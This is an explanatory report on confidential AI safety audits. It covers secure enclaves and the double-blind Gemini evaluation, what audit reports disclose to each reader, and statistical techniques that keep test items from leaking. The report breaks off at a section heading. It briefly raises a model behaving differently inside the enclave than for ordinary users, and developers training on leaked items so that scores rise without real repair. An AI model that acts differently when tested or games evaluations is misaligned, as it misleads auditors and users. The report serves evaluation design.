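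A secure enclave is hardware that keeps data encrypted while processing it, so the machine's operator can't read it. With an ordinary rented cloud computer, the cloud company could look at the customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results.

The enclave uses encryption to guard against snooping. Manufacturers burn secret numbers into suitable chips when they make them. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key, encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave shuts down. Someone who removed and inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

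To check that nobody has swapped the program, the customer uses attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the running software. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key derived from its burned-in secrets, and anyone can use the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. The customer supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new, and sends data only if every hash matches the expected value.

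A matching hash is useful only if the customer knows what software it stands for. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. One honest outsider can then expose a substitution by trying this and publishing a mismatch. The lowest layers of software on the chip are closed, so users have to trust the chip maker for those. Trask and colleagues argue that, with that exception, a cloud company could defeat a properly built enclave only by colluding with the chip maker.

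So far this protects one customer from a cloud company, but an audit has to protect two parties from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires start an enclave with a simple public program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation before entering their balances.

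The millionaires can read the whole program, but in an audit some of the code is secret. A developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets, and an auditor may want to hide how it scores the answers. Each side therefore needs assurance that code it can't read won't copy its secrets out of the enclave. To provide this, each side may black out only code that uses functions from an approved list. The list can include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, since it has no way to send a message, but not one that opens a network connection.

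### The double-blind test of Gemini

Google DeepMind tried this on one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and announced the work in August 2026. Its main partners were OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the PySyft software used to coordinate the process, and two evaluators, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the two sides first agree to work together, and one of them starts an enclave. The side that starts it can switch it off but has no other special power.

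1. **Attestation.** Each side asks the enclave for its signed statement and checks which software is running.
2. **Mock interface.** If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can provide a fake model or a fake set of prompts in the right format. The other side uses the fake to write and debug its code. They can also do this before the enclave starts, or skip it if the model has a standard interface.
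3. **Upload.** The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the auditor sends in the prompts and its own code. Both travel over encrypted connections.
4. **Approval.** Each side reads the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out. A program called syft-restrict certifies that those parts use only approved functions. Nothing runs until both sides agree.
5. **Execution.** The enclave runs the prompts through the model.
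6. **Release.** The enclave sends the result to one or both sides, as they agreed when they submitted the code. They then shut it down.

AVERI tested the model first, using prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve for AILuminate and that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons capable of mass harm, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's institute then tested the same model with private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind did not see the prompts or the replies, and that neither evaluator saw the weights.

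The paper gives no scores for either test. It shows that two organisations could make the process work with real secrets, but not how safe Gemini was. Readers also can't tell whether a model behaves the same inside the enclave as it does for ordinary customers. The partners could check this without exposing any secrets if they ran public prompts in both settings and compared the results.

The closest earlier attempt was a much smaller pilot in 2024, in which OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to run GPT-2 on five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. Both the model and the data were already public, so the pilot tested the system without putting anything at risk. It mainly produced a list of the security features that organisations would want before using the system in practice. The larger advance came in 2026, when Google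 and MLCommons each put a valuable secret on a machine that also held the other's code.

### What Google could still have done

The announcement *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the paper supports a weaker claim.

The team had hoped to run Gemini using only components from open-source libraries, but this would have taken too much engineering work. Some proprietary code therefore went into the enclave without the approved-list check, and AVERI could not inspect it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Code that nobody outside Google has checked could, in principle, save the prompts or send them out.

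Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact version that ran because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google publishes the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process, but the evaluators couldn't fully confirm for themselves that the version that ran matched the public code.

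These gaps matter more because Google was the developer under test, the cloud company and the verifier. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to conspire against the customer. Here the cloud company was also the party the enclave was supposed to keep out. A future test could run on another company's cloud, with the evaluator or the chip maker verifying the attestation.

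Even so, the setup protected the prompts better than a promise would have. With ordinary access, prompts can end up in a training set because someone forgot to exclude a log file. Here, someone at Google would almost certainly have had to plant hidden code or tamper with the verification on purpose. That may be enough for an auditor mainly worried about carelessness, but not for a government agency whose questions would reveal what it knows about an enemy's weapons.

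Model size is another obstacle. The test ran one of Google's smaller models on a single NVIDIA H100 chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from encryption at less than 5%, but they take that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and report no measurement of their own. They think the main bottleneck is now the human work of negotiating agreements and reviewing code.

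Google couldn't see which replies AVERI judged harmful, so it couldn't learn from them or dispute a judgment unless AVERI chose to show it some. This makes it harder for a developer to use its right to correct factual errors before publication. The two sides could agree that an independent reviewer will recheck disputed replies, or that the auditor will disclose a few test items it is ready to retire.

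This effort makes the most sense for test items that the auditor wants to use for years, or that are too sensitive for any company to hold. A no-retention agreement is probably adequate for a test that the auditor plans to replace in a few months. An enclave adds little for attack methods, because the developer has to see them anyway.

### What leaves the enclave

An enclave controls who sees the items, but it doesn't limit what people can work out from the result. If one of the two millionaires has $5 million and learns that the other is richer, he knows the other has more than $5 million, even though the hardware worked perfectly. If he could repeat the comparison with made-up balances, halving the possible range each time, he could find any balance up to a billion dollars, to the nearest dollar, in 30 rounds.

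A model's reply often repeats part of the question, so a developer that received all the replies could reconstruct much of the test. A table of passes and failures for each item reveals less, but still shows the developer how many items there are and how its model did on each. ARC takes this into account in its results for Opus 5, showing a pass or fail for each of the 120 public tasks in ARC-AGI-2 but only an overall percentage for the semi-private set.

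The auditor therefore has to check what the code outputs as carefully as it checks for hidden network connections. Before approving the code, the auditor should settle exactly which figures will leave the enclave and who will receive them. If both sides approve a program that prints every prompt next to its reply and sends the file to the developer, the enclave will run it and the attestation will still be valid.

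## Sorting the report's contents by reader

Besides scores, an audit report describes the test, the model and the ways the model failed. If everyone reads the same version, the auditor has to leave out anything that would be unsafe for even one reader to see. The auditor can usually disclose more by writing separate versions for different readers.

ISED's guidance, Canada's contribution to a series by an international network of government evaluators, distinguishes three groups of readers. The public should get enough to understand the result, but little that would help anyone misuse a model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, can see more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including weaknesses, to improve the model.

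The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, proposes a similar scheme for biology tests in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The public would get the research question, the general method, the main findings and one example question without the dangerous details. Trusted networks would also get the detailed methods and a full account of how someone might use a model to cause harm. Specific weaknesses and private datasets would go only to those who need them for a decision, such as the developer or a government agency.

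This scheme lets the developer see the most, which makes sense for attack methods but not for held-out test items. Those are useful only while the developer can't train on them, so the developer should learn less about them than a government does. Even if its servers received every prompt, the developer doesn't know which replies the auditor marked as failures, or why.

### Private content and public design

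Truong and colleagues propose hiding a test's content and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching a model's answer to the key, and the method for combining the results into one score. They model this approach on the SAT, which they compare with four AI tests, and they rate those four on how private their content is and how open their design is.

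| Test | What the organiser does | Privacy of content | Openness of design | Trust in the organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face recognition test (FRVT) | Runs companies' software on images they never see | Medium to high | Moderate | High |
| SEAL, from Scale AI | Ranks models on unpublished questions by experts | High | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| HELM, from Stanford | Publishes almost every prompt, reply and scoring script | Low | High | High |
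| Chatbot Arena | Lets users type prompts and vote between two anonymous replies | Medium to high | Moderate | Medium to high |

None of the four keeps its content very private while making its design very open. HELM is the most open, so anyone can find its mistakes, but developers can also train on its prompts. It still withholds some medical items to protect patients. SEAL hides both its questions and its scoring thresholds.

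The ratings are the paper's own judgments, and four cases can't establish much. Still, NIST and Chatbot Arena are about equally open, but NIST gets a higher trust rating, probably because it is a government institute with no product to sell. An auditor with commercial ties may have to publish more of its design to be trusted as much. An organiser can also report failures in detail without releasing any test items. NIST has reported how error rates differ by race, age and sex while keeping the images secret, often even after the evaluation.

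The distinction is less clear for scoring. Truong and colleagues classify the scoring rule as content, but also say a public design should include scoring criteria. ISED wants evaluators to make clear the formula and either the judge model's version and prompt or the instructions for human graders. An auditor who follows both papers has to split the scoring rules into a public and a private part.

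### What each part gives away

The table applies the three-reader scheme to everything in a report except the scores.

| Part of the report | What readers can judge from it | What it gives away | For the public | For trusted bodies | For the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the result matters for their own decision | Almost nothing | All of it | All of it | All of it |
| What the test measures | Whether the test deserves its name | Which general skill to practise | A precise definition, including what the test leaves out | The same, plus the skill behind each item | The public definition |
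| How the auditor wrote and checked items | Whether to trust the answer key | Sources that a developer could search for similar questions | Writers' qualifications, checks and number of items | Sources and reviewers' notes | The public account |
| Model version and settings | Whether the result applies to the model on sale | Methods for getting past safeguards | Version, tools, active safeguards and effort spent | Full prompts and methods | Whatever it needs to reproduce a failure |
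| Scoring rules | Whether a pass means what it seems to mean | How to satisfy the scorer | The standard, the kind of scorer and its error rate | Full rubrics and judge prompts | The standard, with reasons for disputed marks |
| Category names | Where the model is weak | What to train for | Broad names | All subcategories | Broad names, plus the area of each serious fault |
| Sample items | How hard and realistic the test is | The item, and the pattern of others like it | One retired or newly written item | As many live items as they need | The public sample |
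| Transcripts | Whether the scorer was right | The item and the model's mistake | Short extracts without identifying details | Full transcripts | Transcripts of new examples |
| Descriptions of failures | How serious the problem is | What to patch, or what to attack | Type, rough frequency and severity | Every failed item | When the fault occurs, with new examples |

The upper rows are mostly safe to publish, and a detailed standard already covers them for chemical and biological tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria in six groups, after asking 23 outside experts for comments. The groups cover the threat, how the test was built and scored, how testers tried to get the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with people, and the interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum for partial credit and a higher bar for full credit. For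 example, a report should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the testers chose those scores in advance.

Many of these details expose nothing about individual questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On SecureBio's recommended version, which requires the model to select every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who knows the answer format can suspect that the models tied because the test was easy.

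Reed and colleagues checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly. But none included an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or said what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons so briefly that readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall or planning.

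STREAM gives credit for a detail that is too sensitive to publish if an independent party has seen it and confirms in the report that it meets the criterion. This gives trusted bodies a clear role, but they can check only what the auditor or developer shows them.

The two schemes disagree about whether to publish the methods used to get a model's best performance. STREAM calls for a list of them in the public report. The Frontier Model Forum reserves the details for trusted networks because the same methods could help someone misuse a model, though it notes that many experts wanted them public. It suggests publishing the hours spent and the general approach, which is a sensible minimum for tests of dangerous abilities. For tests of harmless skills, there is little reason to hide the general wording of the prompts.

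The forum also lets the result affect what is made public. A report would normally name the model, but not if the model is unreleased and has an unfixed weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. Some experts told the forum that a report should give more detail than usual when it claims a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. Outsiders need those details to find any error in the claim, and the details are less dangerous if the claim is right.

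### Category names, scoring rules and vivid examples

A category name tells a developer what to train for. "Privacy" is too broad to help much, but "working out a home address from a holiday photo" describes a training set that a contractor could write in a week. If the report also shows that the model did badly there, the developer knows where to spend its money. (The failure rates in a table of categories can leak more than the names do, which the next section covers.)

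Some evidence suggests that knowing a test's topic isn't enough to raise a model's score on it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Olmo 3, on existing texts that most resembled the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its score barely changed. But even the closest texts they found were not very similar, and none posed a MuSR-like problem. A developer that knows the category can commission the right kind of problem, so this result is only mildly reassuring. For dangerous subjects, the forum would sometimes keep even the subfield private, because naming it may draw attention to a threat.

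Publishing a detailed scoring rule shows developers how to raise their scores. McCaslin and colleagues print sample instructions for an AI grader of laboratory protocols. The grader gives one point for each step that matches a reference answer and deducts nothing for wrong steps. A developer who read this could train its model to list as many steps as possible, which would raise the score even if the protocols got worse. Chatbot Arena has a related problem, according to Truong and colleagues. Its ranking formula is public and fixed, so companies have a reason to tune their models to the voting system.

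Secrecy can also backfire. Truong and colleagues cite theoretical work in which hiding a rule makes the resulting judgments less accurate, because whoever wrote the rule doesn't know what others guess about it. If a developer guesses that a hidden judge penalises any mention of weapons, it may train its model to refuse harmless questions about medieval history.

The auditor should therefore publish the scoring rules' standard of behaviour, such as "the reply must not help someone find a stranger's address", but can keep the item-by-item rubrics and the judge's exact prompt private. Readers also need to know how reliable the scorer is. The AAIMES Network's *Best Practice*, from the same group of government evaluators as ISED's guidance, recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. The auditor can safely publish the level of agreement, which is probably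 more useful to most readers than the rubric.

Publishing a test item as a vivid example makes it unreliable for future testing. Readers remember it, journalists quote it and people post their own attempts at it, so copies spread well beyond the report. Removing the exact question from training data then isn't enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, partial solutions and discussions can still point a model to the answer.

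Models that search the web can find the example even if they never trained on it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI research agent questions from six public medical tests and recorded the pages it opened. Copies of the oldest exam questions are all over the web. In one such test, MedMCQA, the agent came across a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions, and it got more than 95% of those right. The researchers estimated that overall scores were inflated by up to 4%. One example in an audit report is far less exposed than a whole exam, but the auditor should assume that the example is useless for testing from the day it is published.

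Reed and colleagues still favour publishing one example, since this is much less risky than publishing a whole test. They are right that a test of several hundred items can easily lose one. The larger risk is that the example may reveal the pattern of all the others.

ISED suggests using synthetic examples, written for the report, when the real ones are too dangerous to show. This protects the test only if the writer starts from scratch, because a reworded live item still reveals what the test contains. Retired items are a good alternative if no items still in use follow their pattern.

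Whichever kind of example the auditor uses, under STREAM the report should state whether it is representative. The most vivid example is often the worst failure, so publishing it can mislead readers as well as use up a test item. STREAM's sample text gives the question's difficulty rank, which would let readers correct for this.

### One finding in three versions

Suppose an auditor tests an AI assistant that plans household events. Each of the 300 secret items is a conversation in which the user asks for a dinner party plan and later changes one detail. The assistant passes if it carries the change through the whole plan. It fails on 72 items, or 24%. Of these failures, 58 are among the 100 conversations where the change affects a quantity, and 14 are among the 200 where it affects a date or a place.

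The public version could read:

> When users changed a detail partway through a conversation, the assistant updated only part of its plan in about a quarter of cases. Most of these failures involved quantities. For example, a user planned a book club for eight people and then expected twelve, and the assistant added four chairs but left the food unchanged. The auditor wrote this example for the report, and it is typical of the failures in the test.

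The report uses the word "quantities" but doesn't mention dinner parties. The word helps the developer prepare for the test, but it is worth including because someone who orders supplies through the assistant needs to know about the problem, while someone who only books rooms can worry less.

A trusted body gets the 300 conversations, all the replies, the scoring rubric and a note on doubtful marks:

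> The automatic scorer and two human graders disagreed on nine replies. In four of them, the assistant asked whether to change the rest of the plan. The auditor counted these four as failures. If they count as passes, the failure rate falls from 24% to 22.7%.

A reader at the trusted body can decide whether asking a question should count as a failure and check whether the book club example is typical.

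The developer needs to reproduce the fault:

> The fault occurs when a quantity affects two parts of a plan and the user changes it after the assistant has written both. The assistant corrects only the part that the user mentioned last. It makes no mistake if the user asks for the whole plan again. The attachment contains 20 new conversations about hiking trips, school fairs and fence painting, with the assistant's replies. The assistant fails on 17 of them.

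This is more useful to an engineer than the 72 failed transcripts alone, because the auditor has worked out when the fault appears. The developer also gets three conversations that the assistant handled correctly, which help narrow down the cause.

### Telling developers enough to fix the fault

Developers need to be able to reproduce a fault to repair it. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists feedback on specific attacks as one benefit of outside testing, because it lets a developer strengthen its safeguards. But the institute also wants to avoid revealing its full testing methodology, and writes that it still has to work out with companies how much to share.

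If the auditor shares too much, the developer may patch only the cases it saw. A developer with the dinner party transcripts could train on a few thousand dinner parties and pass the next test, while the assistant still ordered the wrong amount of paint. Users would then be worse off than if nobody had tested the assistant, because a good audit result would encourage them to rely on it.

The auditor can avoid handing over the test by giving the developer new examples of the same fault, as in the invented report. The auditor has to run each example to check that the model fails on it, since the auditor may be wrong about the cause. The examples should also differ from the secret items in setting and structure. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR in half and trained Olmo 3 on one half, in the original wording or in rewritten versions. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on *both*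 halves. In a more realistic run, rewritten items made up only 4 in 10,000 of the training examples, and scores on unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

The gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests. This evidence is weaker, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the test compared with MuSR, but it still gives good reason to doubt that a higher score on unseen items of the same kind proves a general fix. MLCommons, for example, draws its practice prompts from the same pool as its official ones, so a developer could learn the pool's style without making its chatbot much safer elsewhere.

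A retest should therefore include three kinds of items. In the household example, suppose the developer reports a fix and the auditor measures how often the assistant still gets a changed quantity wrong:

| Items in the retest | Memorised the examples | Learned the settings | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 examples the developer received | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| New conversations about hikes, fairs and fences | 55% | 8% | 6% |
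| Conversations in settings the developer never saw | 57% | 54% | 7% |

Only the last row distinguishes a repair from a patch that works only in the settings used in the examples. The auditor can use the secret dinner party items for that row, as long as the developer hasn't worked out what they are about. To be surer, it can add another unseen setting, such as a factory schedule. The auditor should also check for side effects, because an assistant that asks for confirmation after every change would pass all three rows but be very annoying to use.

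Auditors often don't have time for all this before a release, so it helps to write the feedback examples before testing starts. UK AISI already separates the tasks it uses to find good prompts from the tasks it uses for scoring, so that it doesn't overestimate what a model can do. An auditor could set aside a third group of tasks for feedback, covering the faults it expects, and later write new examples only for faults it didn't expect.

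Sometimes the developer should get the original test item anyway. The developer may dispute the mark, the auditor may be unable to produce the fault any other way, or the failure may be dangerous enough that even a narrow patch is worth having today. Replacing an item takes an expert a few hours or days, which is worth it to fix a fault that could hurt someone. After sharing the item, the auditor should retire it and score the model's next version on other items.

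The developer should get the full attack methods from the start. ISED suggests sending them securely to the developer or to a government institute. The Frontier Model Forum would allow wider sharing once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months. The retest needs attacks the developer hasn't seen, because blocking one known wording shows very little about whether the model will block others.

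## Checking what the numbers in one report reveal

Once an auditor has decided which details to publish, it still has to check the figures, because a reader can sometimes use simple arithmetic to turn a summary back into results for single prompts. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 400 hidden prompts, each asking for something harmful, and gets 23 unsafe replies. The draft report contains this table:

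| Category | Prompts | Unsafe replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 150 | 9 | 6.00% |
| Privacy | 120 | 4 | 3.33% |
| Self-harm | 80 | 6 | 7.50% |
| Drugs | 38 | 1 | 2.63% |
| Weapons | 12 | 3 | 25.00% |
| All | 400 | 23 | 5.75% |

### Getting the counts back from a percentage

The auditor might leave out the table and print only the headline, "5.75%, with a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points", but a reader could still work out both the 23 and the 400 from those figures.

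The usual 95% margin for a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.0575 and a margin of 0.023, *n* is about 394. The auditor rounded the margin, so *n* could be anywhere from 377 to 411. But the number of unsafe replies must be a whole number, and in that range only 23 out of 400 rounds to 5.75%. The nearest alternatives, 22 out of 382 and 22 out of 383, round to 5.76% and 5.74%.

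This is usually harmless, since most auditors can safely publish the size of a test. It matters if the auditor left out the counts to keep them secret.

### What a count reveals about single prompts

If the weapons row had read "0 of 12", every reader would know that all 12 replies were safe, and "12 of 12" would mean that all were unsafe. Either summary figure would disclose the outcome of every item in the cell.

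The actual result, 3 of 12, reveals less. Twelve replies, each safe or unsafe, can form 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, and 220 of these contain exactly three unsafe replies. A reader with no other information can rule out about 95% of the patterns, but can only give each prompt a one in four chance of having produced an unsafe reply.

Schools have the same problem when they publish exam results. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Statistical Methods for Protecting Personally Identifiable Information in Aggregate Reporting* (2010) gives the example of a school where all seven fourth-graders with special education plans scored below "Proficient" in mathematics. The group was larger than the state's minimum reporting size of five, so the school could publish the group's results. But classmates who knew which children had such plans could then tell that each of them had scored below "Proficient".

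A count over *n* items can take *n* + 1 values, so on average it reveals at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For 400 prompts the limit is about 8.6 bits, while a full list of outcomes could reveal 400. If 23 of the 400 replies were unsafe, there are still about 1.4 × 10³⁷ possible patterns of safe and unsafe replies. The five category counts together can reveal up to 29.5 bits, more than three times the limit for the single total.

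Because the limit is an average, it doesn't protect against extreme results. A count of 0 out of 400 would disclose all 400 outcomes.

### Who could use the outcomes

Outcomes don't reveal the wording of the hidden prompts. A stranger who learns that the chatbot passed all 12 weapons prompts still can't reproduce any of them.

A developer that kept its logs already has the prompts and replies, and lacks only the auditor's marks. It can also sort the prompts into categories by reading them, so a count of unsafe replies in each category reveals more. If eight of the 12 weapons replies were plain refusals, the three unsafe ones must be among the other four, which leaves four possible combinations instead of 220.

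With the marks, the developer could patch only the failed prompts or train its own copy of the auditor's judge. Results from a knowledge test can reveal more, including the correct answers. If a model gets 12 of 12 virology questions right, the developer can use the model's logged answers as an answer key. On yes-or-no questions, a score of 0 out of 12 is just as useful, because the developer can reverse every answer.

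The precautions below are worth taking mainly when the developer has seen the prompts. If the test ran in a secure enclave and the developer received neither prompts nor replies, the auditor can publish more exact counts.

### Subtracting one result from another

If the auditor drops a badly worded prompt after publication and corrects the result from 23 failures in 400 to 22 in 399, anyone can compare the two reports and see that the reply to that prompt had counted as unsafe. A corrected result of 23 in 399 would show that it had counted as safe.

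Learning about single items in this way is called differencing. The UK's Government Analysis Function, which issues guidance for government statisticians, gives the example of one table about children aged 0 to 4 and another about children aged 0 to 5. A reader can subtract the first table's figures from the second's to get figures for five-year-olds, even though neither table lists them separately.

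The same thing can happen within a single audit report. If the main table covers all 400 prompts and an appendix covers the 398 in English, subtracting one from the other gives the combined result for the two in other languages. Before publishing, the auditor should subtract every pair of overlapping results and check what the difference reveals. One exposed outcome may do little damage, but such leaks can build up over many reports.

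### Scores that can identify every answer

A plain count reveals little because very different patterns produce the same number. Other ways of scoring can be much more revealing.

Suppose an auditor tests a model on four prompts and assigns penalty points to each failure by severity. If each failure adds one point, the total can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. If failures on the four prompts add 1, 2, 4 and 8 points respectively, each of the 16 possible combinations of passes and failures gives a different total. A total of 11 can only be 1 + 2 + 8, so the model failed the first, second and fourth prompts.

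Researchers have used the same idea to attack machine-learning contests. In some contests, entrants submit the probability that each hidden answer is "yes", and the organiser returns a score called the log-loss. To calculate it, the organiser takes the natural logarithm of the probability the entrant gave to each true answer, averages these logarithms and reverses the sign, so lower scores are better.

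Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy*, show that an entrant can choose the probabilities so that every possible set of answers gives a different score. For two items, the entrant submits 5/7 and 11/13, whatever the questions are:

| True answers | Probabilities given to the true answers | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 5/7 and 11/13 | 0.25 |
| No, yes | 2/7 and 11/13 | 0.71 |
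| Yes, no | 5/7 and 2/13 | 1.10 |
| No, no | 2/7 and 2/13 | 1.56 |

If the organiser returns 1.10, the entrant knows that the first answer is yes and the second is no. It can then submit those answers and get a perfect score without building a model. With three items, the entrant adds 17/19. The method works because 5, 11 and 17 are prime, and a product of primes can be factored in only one way, so the entrant can tell from the factors which answers were "yes". A version based on powers of two works for any number of items.

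In practice, the precision of the score limits this attack. A score between 0 and 10 with three decimal places can take about 10,000 values, enough to distinguish all the possible patterns for at most 13 items. For 400 items, the organiser would have to publish a score with about 121 digits.

Another common score, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" item above a randomly chosen "no" item. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example in which an entrant submits the guesses 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 for four items. If the reported AUC is 0.75, the correct answers must be yes-no-yes-no, because no other set of answers produces that score. The entrant would learn less from a perfect AUC of 1, because three sets of answers produce it.

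On larger tests the entrant can usually recover only part of the key. In another of Whitehill's examples, an entrant scores an AUC of 0.985 on 100 items and knows that 55 of the answers are "yes". The 17 items it ranked highest must then be "yes" and the seven it ranked lowest must be "no". The number of answer sets that fit a given AUC grows exponentially with test size. By Whitehill's formula, at least 4 × 10¹⁷ sets fit an AUC of 0.75 on 400 items, which is too many to check one by one.

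Adding a little noise to the score may not stop a determined attacker. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* that an attacker who knows the maximum error can choose predictions that make the possible scores differ by more than the noise can hide. The attack again requires very precise arithmetic. They suggest adding enough noise to leave real doubt about any recovered answer.

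The log-loss attacks assume that the attacker chooses a number for every item, knows the formula and the number of items, and gets back a precise score covering all of them. A written audit of a language model rarely works this way. The auditor marks each of the model's text replies as safe or unsafe, and the report gives a rate. Even a developer that tampered with its model's replies would get back only one of 401 possible counts.

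The attacks are more relevant when auditors test a safety filter, because the developer's software gives each message a risk score. The 2021 paper shows how to hide the attack inside an ordinary-looking neural network. An auditor can report the filter's AUC to two decimal places, which leaves only 101 possible values, or publish the share of harmful messages the filter caught at one fixed setting.

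### Rounding

Every remedy makes the report somewhat less useful. The Government Analysis Function advises statisticians to aim only for enough uncertainty to cast doubt on any apparent disclosure, because making disclosure impossible can ruin the data.

Rounding the headline figure to a whole percentage stops readers from using subtraction to expose the dropped prompt. Both 23 out of 400 and 22 out of 399 become 6%, which could stand for any count from 22 to 25. The lost decimal meant little, because the margin of error is 2.3 points.

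The margin needs rounding as well. A reader who sees "6%, with a margin of 2.3 points" and knows the test had 400 prompts can narrow the count to 23 or 24. Reporting the margin as "about 2 points" avoids this.

Rounding fails to hide the exact count when a result lies near a rounding boundary. If the original count had been 22 failures out of 400 prompts, the headline would have been 6%. Dropping one failure would leave 21 out of 399, or 5%. Only this pair of counts fits the change from 6% to 5%, so a reader who knows that the auditor removed a single prompt can work out both the exact count and the outcome of the dropped prompt. An auditor can avoid this by comparing the rounded figures before it issues a correction and, if they differ, waiting until it has several prompts to replace.

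Rounding also hides little in small categories. In a row of 100 prompts or fewer, each whole percentage matches at most one count. The fraud row has 150 prompts, but a rounded rate of 6% still matches only a count of nine. If the auditor rounded every rate in the draft table to a whole percentage, a reader could recover the exact count in four of the five rows and narrow the fifth, privacy, to three or four.

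Statisticians sometimes round counts instead, for example to the nearest multiple of three. The five rows would then be 9, 3, 6, 0 and 3, which add up to 21, but the rounded total would be 24. The Government Analysis Function warns that rounded tables often don't add up. It also recommends that rounded zeros look the same as real ones, since marking the difference makes the original numbers easier to recover.

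The National Center for Education Statistics prefers percentage ranges that get wider as groups get smaller and never show an exact zero. For groups of more than 300 pupils, it generally allows whole percentages, but 0% and 1% both become "at most 1%". For 41 to 100 pupils, the ranges are about five points wide and the lowest is "at most 5%". For 10 to 20 pupils, they are about ten points wide and the lowest is "at most 20%".

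Under these rules the weapons result would become "21–29%", but three is the only count out of 12 in that range, so anyone who knows there were 12 prompts can work out the exact result. The Center tells schools not to publish the size of each group, which makes this harder for a curious parent, but a developer can count the weapons prompts in its logs. An auditor may as well publish the number of prompts, since readers need it to judge the result, and protect small rows in another way.

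### Merging, hiding and adding noise

The auditor can merge the two smallest categories into one called "drugs and weapons", with four unsafe replies out of 50. The merged rate of 8% hides the most alarming figure in the table, the 25% for weapons. That figure was imprecise, since a 95% interval for 3 out of 12 runs from roughly 9% to 53%, but readers would still want to know that the chatbot had given unsafe help with weapons. The auditor can add the sentence "At least one reply about weapons was unsafe." On its own, this rules out only one of the 4,096 patterns.

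Merging doesn't always work at the first attempt. In one of the Government Analysis Function's examples, a table of women claiming benefits, merging three younger age groups removed the disclosures in those groups, but counts of one and two remained among women over 59.

If the auditor instead prints a dash for the weapons result, a reader can still work out that it is three, because the other four rows contain 20 unsafe replies and the total is 23. The auditor therefore has to hide a second result too, such as the one for drugs. The reader can then work out only that the two categories had four unsafe replies between them, so the weapons result could be anything from zero to four.

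Statisticians call this secondary suppression. Leaving out the total also solves the problem, but sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, part of a statistics handbook, notes that readers then lose the overall figure. Omitting it would make little sense in an audit, where the overall rate is usually the main finding.

Suppression can remove most of a table. In the benefits example, the Government Analysis Function had to hide nine of the 12 cells and concluded that little useful information remained. For a simple list of categories, hiding two cells gives readers the same information as merging them, and merging is easier to read. Hiding cells makes more sense in a table that divides results in two ways, such as by category and by language, because merging a whole row would obscure results that were safe to publish.

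Another option is to add noise to each count, such as a random whole number from −2 to 2. This would barely affect the precision of the total, whose margin of error would grow from 2.28 to 2.38 points. For the 12 weapons prompts, however, the noise would be almost as large as the chance error already in the count. Another chapter of the handbook, sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, lists the cell key method as well established. It gives the same cell the same noise every time, so nobody can average it away by requesting the table repeatedly.

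Adding noise means publishing numbers that the auditor knows may be wrong, which is a particular drawback in a safety audit. The report could list two unsafe replies about weapons for a chatbot that gave none. Rounded figures and ranges are a better choice for a single report because they are imprecise but true.

### AILuminate's five grades

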